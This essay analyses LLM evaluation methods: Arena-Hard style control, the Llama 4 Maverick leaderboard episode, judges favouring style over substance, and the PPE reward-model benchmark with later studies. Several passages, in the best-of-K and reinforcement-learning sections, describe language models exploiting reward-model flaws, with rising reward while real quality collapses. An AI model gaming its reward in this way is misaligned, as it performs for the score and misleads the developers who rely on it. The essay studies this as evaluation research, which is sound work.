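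Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game style-controlled scores by changing length or Markdown. Testing four simple instructions is not enough to support that conclusion, since a developer could train a model against the corrected score to find what still raises it. The correction may also be too large. With style control, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 28.9 with the instruction to add detail and 33.2 without it. Either the extra detail made its answers worse or the regression overcorrected for length. The paper also doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5 in this experiment but 55.7 on the main leaderboard. That gap is larger than the effect of the extra detail, though it doesn't affect comparisons within the experiment.

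### The 98.6% figure

The Arena-Hard paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, compared with 93.2% for the overall English ranking. The higher figure compares style-controlled judgments with style-controlled votes on hard prompts. The paper's other comparisons show where the improvement came from. The last column gives the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, calculated from the reported Kendall correlation, which is based on counting such pairs.

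| Arena-Hard scores | Human votes | Rank correlation | Confidence agreement | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | All English prompts | 93.2% | 90.9% | 19 of 190 |
| Uncontrolled | Hard prompts | 96.7% | 98.6% | 12 of 190 |
| Uncontrolled | Hard prompts, style-controlled | 94.9% | 94.4% | 14 of 190 |
| Style-controlled | Hard prompts, style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% | 6 of 190 |

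Switching to votes on hard prompts accounts for 3.5 points of the rise in rank correlation, and controlling both the votes and the judge's verdicts for style adds 1.9. Confidence agreement had already reached 98.6% without style control. Controlling only the votes for style made them match the judge's verdicts less closely, because those verdicts still favored long and formatted answers.

Style control therefore increases agreement between the judge and the voters, but only by six pairs among 20 models. For predicting how a model will rank with Arena users in general, the 93.2% figure is more relevant than the headline figure, because those users also ask easy questions and their votes partly reflect a preference for style.

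### Tone and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

Length and Markdown do not cover everything about how an answer reads. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and tone. Li was the third of the four contributors. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and the regression estimated an effect for each:

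| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 |

The coefficients for headers, lists and bold text were all below 0.03. Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, while emojis had almost no effect of their own. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects differences in the answers' length and in which models wrote them. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. With the new features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

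The Maverick model was already in dispute because Meta had entered a version on the Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that differed from the one it released for download. Willison (2025), in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*, reproduces the statement of 8 April in which LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules for providers. A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

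The episode shows that a style-control regression can correct only for the features that someone has thought to measure. A company that optimizes a model for votes may find other features that win votes before anyone measures them. Requiring providers to submit the model they release deals with the mismatch more directly, although they can still tune that model for the Arena.

### Whether length is a bias or a sign of quality

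LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. If voters choose the answer because it is right, the regression may still attribute some of the win to length, and the corrected ranking will penalize the model for a good explanation. Li and his co-authors hoped to run trials that randomly varied the length or formatting of answers, but they do not appear to have published any.

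Later studies on other platforms confirm that long answers win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes cast in the data company's own chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wordy model, from first place to fourth. *RSI Arena* estimated length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 in two rounds of voting. Both margins of error are wide and include the Arena's 0.249, and the first also includes zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adapted the method to Compar:IA, a French voting site, using a model with thirteen features.

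These studies repeat the regression, so they have the same difficulty with cause and effect. Scale AI, for example, included loading time in its regression and found that users preferred answers that took longer to appear, though hardly anyone enjoys waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that something the regression omits explains the pattern. Slower models may give better answers to some questions. Controlling for loading time moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh, and part of that drop could be a penalty for useful work. Controlling for length could penalize useful work in the same way.

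It is better to read the style-controlled and uncontrolled rankings together than to treat the controlled one as a measure of pure substance. Arena publishes both versions for text, images, search and documents. A large gap between a model's two ranks shows that its position depends heavily on its style, but a different kind of test is needed to find out whether that style helped anyone.

### The charge that judges put style first

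*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) makes a more serious objection, using Arena-Hard as its case study. It argues that LLM judges give more weight to presentation than to truth or safety. Feuer also led the later paper *When Judgment Becomes Noise*.

In the first experiment, as in that later paper, the judges rated answers on five criteria and gave an overall preference. The models tested were mostly versions of Llama-3-8B with different training. Averaged over four judges, the models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

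The strong correlation for style does not prove that style drove the verdicts. The same judge produced both scores, so a favourable overall impression could have raised its rating for style. Differences in the models' overall quality may also have inflated the correlations, as in the later paper.

The second experiment is stronger because it changed the answers directly. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best-scoring model and altered them in one way at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

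| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A judge that penalizes brevity almost five times as heavily as a factual error is a poor guide to which model to trust. Some of the penalty for brevity may be specific to GPT-4o-mini, which *PRIMEAPE* found to favor long answers especially strongly and which is not Arena-Hard's default judge. The experiment also did not compare the judge with human voters. People would probably dislike gratuitous sarcasm too, and Chiang and colleagues had found that Arena users often missed factual errors.

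The paper's training results support the same conclusion. A round of training on preferred and rejected answers raised one model's Arena-Hard score, which is based on a judge's preferences, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, and its ability to follow instructions barely changed.

Style control answers only part of this. Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard's standard scoring, and correcting for length would probably reduce the penalty for compressed answers. It would do little about sarcasm, because Arena-Hard's version of style control has no term for tone. It also cannot fix the weak response to errors, because if a judge overlooks a false statement, the regression has no record of the mistake. High agreement with style-controlled votes doesn't show that a judge catches errors, since voters may have missed the same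 ones. As an alternative, Feuer and colleagues proposed SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety in which every question has a known answer.

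## PPE: testing reward models before they are used in training

The real test of a reward model is how well the language model it helps to train performs. That test requires completing a training run and asking people to compare the new model's answers with those of others. Arena says such training can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, so developers can't try every candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of cheaper tests meant to predict the result. They checked the predictions by running the full test on nine reward models. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

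Li traces PPE to Athene-70B, a language model whose training he co-led. The Athene team started from Meta's Llama-3-70B, trained a reward model on preferences collected from AI models, and used it for reinforcement learning. Li says that comparing seven answers at a time worked better than comparing two. But the team could judge a reward model only by completing a training run with it, and PPE was an attempt to make that unnecessary.

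### Human votes and checkable answers

PPE's first dataset contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 models, with votes from 6,120 people. Just over half of the prompts are in English. Frick and colleagues sampled the battles so that each model appeared about equally often. They favoured models already trained with RLHF because they expected those models' answers to be harder to tell apart.

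The second dataset has 2,555 questions that a program can mark. They come from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and following exact instructions. Each question has 32 answers, all from one of four models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini. The team generally dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. PPE's wrong answers are mistakes the models made on their own, whereas some earlier tests created wrong answers by altering right ones. A reward model has to tell these mistakes from correct answers by the same model, as it would in training.

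The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of battles in which the reward model scores the voter's preferred answer higher. It leaves out ties, and guessing would score 50%. Ranking correlation uses all of a reward model's pairwise results to rank the 20 models, then compares that ranking with the voters' ranking. PPE also takes confidence agreement and two other measures from Arena-Hard.

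For the checkable questions, PPE plots best-of-K curves. The reward model scores K answers, and the curve shows how often the highest-scoring one is correct as K goes from 1 to 32. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct. A perfect reward model would select a correct answer 50% of the time with one answer, 75% with two and 94% with four. A reward model no better than chance would stay at 50%.

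Some curves rise and then fall, a pattern Frick and colleagues saw in many reward models on the programming questions. A larger set of answers is more likely to contain a right one, but also more likely to contain a wrong one with some feature that the reward model overrates. If the reward model picks that wrong answer, the larger set gives a worse result. A language model in training can find and exploit the same weakness.

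No reward model or judge agreed with voters very often. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, had an accuracy of 66.6%, and GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judge prompt had 67.7%. Part of the shortfall comes from the votes, since even experts had agreed with Arena users on only 73% to 83% of battles. More worryingly, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just prefers the longer answer, scored 59.8%, better than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. On the programming questions, it was right only 31% of the time.

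### The training experiment

Frick and colleagues trained their language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. DPO needs no reinforcement learning, because it derives a score for each answer from the language model's own probabilities:

s(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before training. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The score is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely. DPO puts the two answers' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to increase the probability that the chosen answer wins, which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

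The team collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena battles and the rest from two of the checkable benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each. Each of the nine reward models then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. That place was the same for all the reward models, so their training sets differed only in how they had ranked the answers.

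DPO on these sets produced nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between 10 and 16 September 2024, Arena users compared them with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Ranking correlation | Arena Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 93.2% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 90.5% | 1209 |
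| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 76.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 69.0% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 89.2% | 1189 |
| *No training* | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 88.1% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 95.5% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 76.4% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 86.0% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The top four models clearly improved on the untrained one. Four others scored 2 to 6 points below it, but their confidence intervals overlap with its own, so the training may have made no difference. The best result, a gain of 38 points, corresponds to winning about 55% of battles against the untrained model. Using a large reward model did not guarantee a good result, since the one with 340 billion parameters came last.

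### Why accuracy on pairs and accuracy of rankings differ

Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena Scores, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80, when accuracy was measured on the prompt categories where a reward model was weaker. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. That is plausible, but with nine reward models the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is not meaningful.

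Ranking correlation was almost useless for predicting whether training with a reward model would produce an improvement. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other reward model in the experiment, but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy, and training with it produced no improvement. Training with OffsetBias-8B, which ranked the models worst, produced a clear improvement.

The two measures can differ this much because random mistakes cancel out in a ranking. GPT-4o, with Arena-Hard's prompt, agreed with voters on about 67% of pairs but had a ranking correlation of 96%. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and the judge agrees with the voter 67% of the time, whichever model won. The judge will pick A in

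0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 40% = 53.4%

of battles. A's lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 7, but A is still ahead. Each model appears in about 1,600 of PPE's battles, which is usually enough to detect a lead of that size. Mistakes don't cancel if they consistently favour certain models. The preference for longer answers gave 59.8% accuracy but a ranking correlation of only 34%, because some models habitually write more than others.

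During training, a reward model compares answers to a prompt that all come from the same language model, so knowing which models are generally better doesn't help. Each wrong judgment can also put a bad example into the training data. Arena-Hard's close match with the Arena's ranking is therefore good evidence that its judge can compare models, but it doesn't show that the judge would work well for training one.

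Arena now uses a reward model for the task that requires only a good ranking. Arena trained its AutoEval system on millions of votes, and the system gives new models a provisional score within an hour. On models released after April 2026, its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart.

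### How strong the evidence is

A correlation from nine data points is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for 0.77 runs from 0.2 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. The two Athene reward models also account for much of it. Using the figures in the table, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the final Arena Score, which falls to 0.28 without the Athene models. (The reported 0.77 probably comes from a particular category of prompts or a slightly different calculation.)

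Four of PPE's nine authors, including Frick and Li, had helped make Athene. This is not much reason to suspect the scores, since Arena users voted without knowing the models' names. But the two reward models are related, so they are not really independent evidence. Something else about how the team built them could explain both their accuracy and their success in training.

Frick and colleagues also compared many possible predictors, trying seven measures in each of seven categories for human votes and at least five measures on each of five benchmarks for checkable answers. That makes at least 74 correlations. With nine data points, about one in twenty unrelated measures would show a correlation beyond 0.67 in either direction by chance. The best of the 74 is therefore likely to overstate the true correlation, though the finding is probably not pure luck, because the measures overlap and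 the team had a sensible reason to expect accuracy to matter.

PPE may also predict success on the Arena better than success elsewhere, because it measures accuracy on Arena votes, most of the training prompts came from the same pool of battles, and Arena users judged the results. When the team used style-controlled Arena Scores as the outcome, the correlations fell slightly for the human-vote tests but did not change for the tests with checkable answers.

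The best-of-K scores were poor predictors. Frick and colleagues suggest that these scores matter less for DPO because it is off-policy. The training answers all came from the original model, so the model being trained has less opportunity to discover answers that its reward model overrates. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the experiment used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. It may matter more that the curves measure correctness, while the voters chose the answers they liked.

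Scores on PPE's predecessor, RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning, correlated negatively with the final Arena Scores. But the team had picked reward models that were popular and did well on RewardBench. When all the candidates score highly on a test, the remaining differences can easily be noise, or a sign that some developers tuned their models to it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.94 between RewardBench and PPE's human-vote accuracy among 17 reward models with a much wider range of quality. The two tests largely identify the same reward models as bad and differ mainly in how they rank the best ones.

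### Later tests with reinforcement learning

The PPE paper acknowledges that its results might not hold for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Under PPO the language model keeps writing new answers during training, so it has many chances to find flaws in the reward model.

Malik and colleagues tested this while building RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick one correct answer from four. Its scores predicted best-of-N sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model chooses among finished answers and no training takes place. For PPO they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, and averaged its results on nine automatic benchmarks. The model had scored 54.1 before PPO. Their results include PPE scores for the same reward models:

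| Reward models | PPE accuracy on human votes | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, matched to the language model | 59.5–63.5% | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on flipped preferences | 36.2–62.2% | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five from another model family or trained on other prompts | 61.0–63.5% | 54.5–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between PPE accuracy and the score after PPO is about 0.89. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is about −0.3. PPE is therefore useful for spotting terrible reward models but not for choosing between decent ones. It isn't reliable even for spotting terrible ones, because one of the three bad models scored 62.2%, higher than four of the nine good ones. That model scored clearly lower than the good ones on RewardBench 2.

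A reward model's fit with the language model mattered more than its benchmark score. Three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17 but barely improved the Tulu model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model. This is not a direct replication of the PPE work, because they measured performance on benchmarks, while PPE was meant to predict human votes.

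Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that two LLM judges with almost identical PPE accuracy on human votes gave very different results in training. Qwen3-14B scored 65.2% and RRM-32B scored 65.1%. The team used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B model by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of reasoning, coding and general tasks, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

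Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic answer but give its bulleted list as the reason, and a model trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists. On PPE, 62.4% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an unsound explanation, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges they tested in training, PPE accuracy correlated with the outcome at only 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.963 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation was also sound.

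The low correlation is partly due to the narrow range of the judges' PPE scores, which all lay between about 62% and 66%. The high correlation needs independent confirmation, because there were few judges, several were versions the team had trained itself, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided which judges' explanations matched them. The comparison between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B is harder to dismiss, because it shows that two judges with equal accuracy can have opposite effects.

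*R-Align* also suggests that PPE's human votes no longer separate strong judges well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8%, GPT-5 in its thinking mode 64.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 62.7%. A combination of judges from 2024 had already reached 68.6%. Prompts and settings differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but agreement with these votes has improved little despite years of progress in AI. Newer models may notice errors that the voters missed, or the votes may be too noisy for any judge to predict much better.

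*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used PPE's checkable answers to study why judges fail, comparing what models can solve with what they can judge. The models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly. Training a 7-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem before giving a verdict raised its accuracy on these answers from 56.7% to 65.5%. Arena-Hard had already prompted its judge to write its own answer first.

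Other work explains why a single accuracy figure can mislead. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard result after RLHF. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the language model's answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy wrongly treats all of a reward model's errors as harmful, though their effects on training differ. For example, an error about an answer the language model would never write may do no damage.

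A more direct approach is to test a reward model on answers from the language model it will train. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used this approach to predict the effect of changing a reward model. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them with the old and new reward models. If the scores of answers with more lists rose most, they predicted that training would produce more lists. In 54 training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which their forecasts were consistent.

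Predicting whether the answers would actually get better was harder. Wang and colleagues used stronger reward models as the standard of quality and measured how far the reward overstated it. Over the first 30 training steps, their forecasts ranked the edits almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking of their experimental edits had reversed, although the ranking of three realistic upgrades had held. The language model had changed during training, so the answers used for the forecast no longer represented what it wrote. PPE's answers come from other models and never change, so they are easy to reuse but even less representative of the answers a reward model will score in training.
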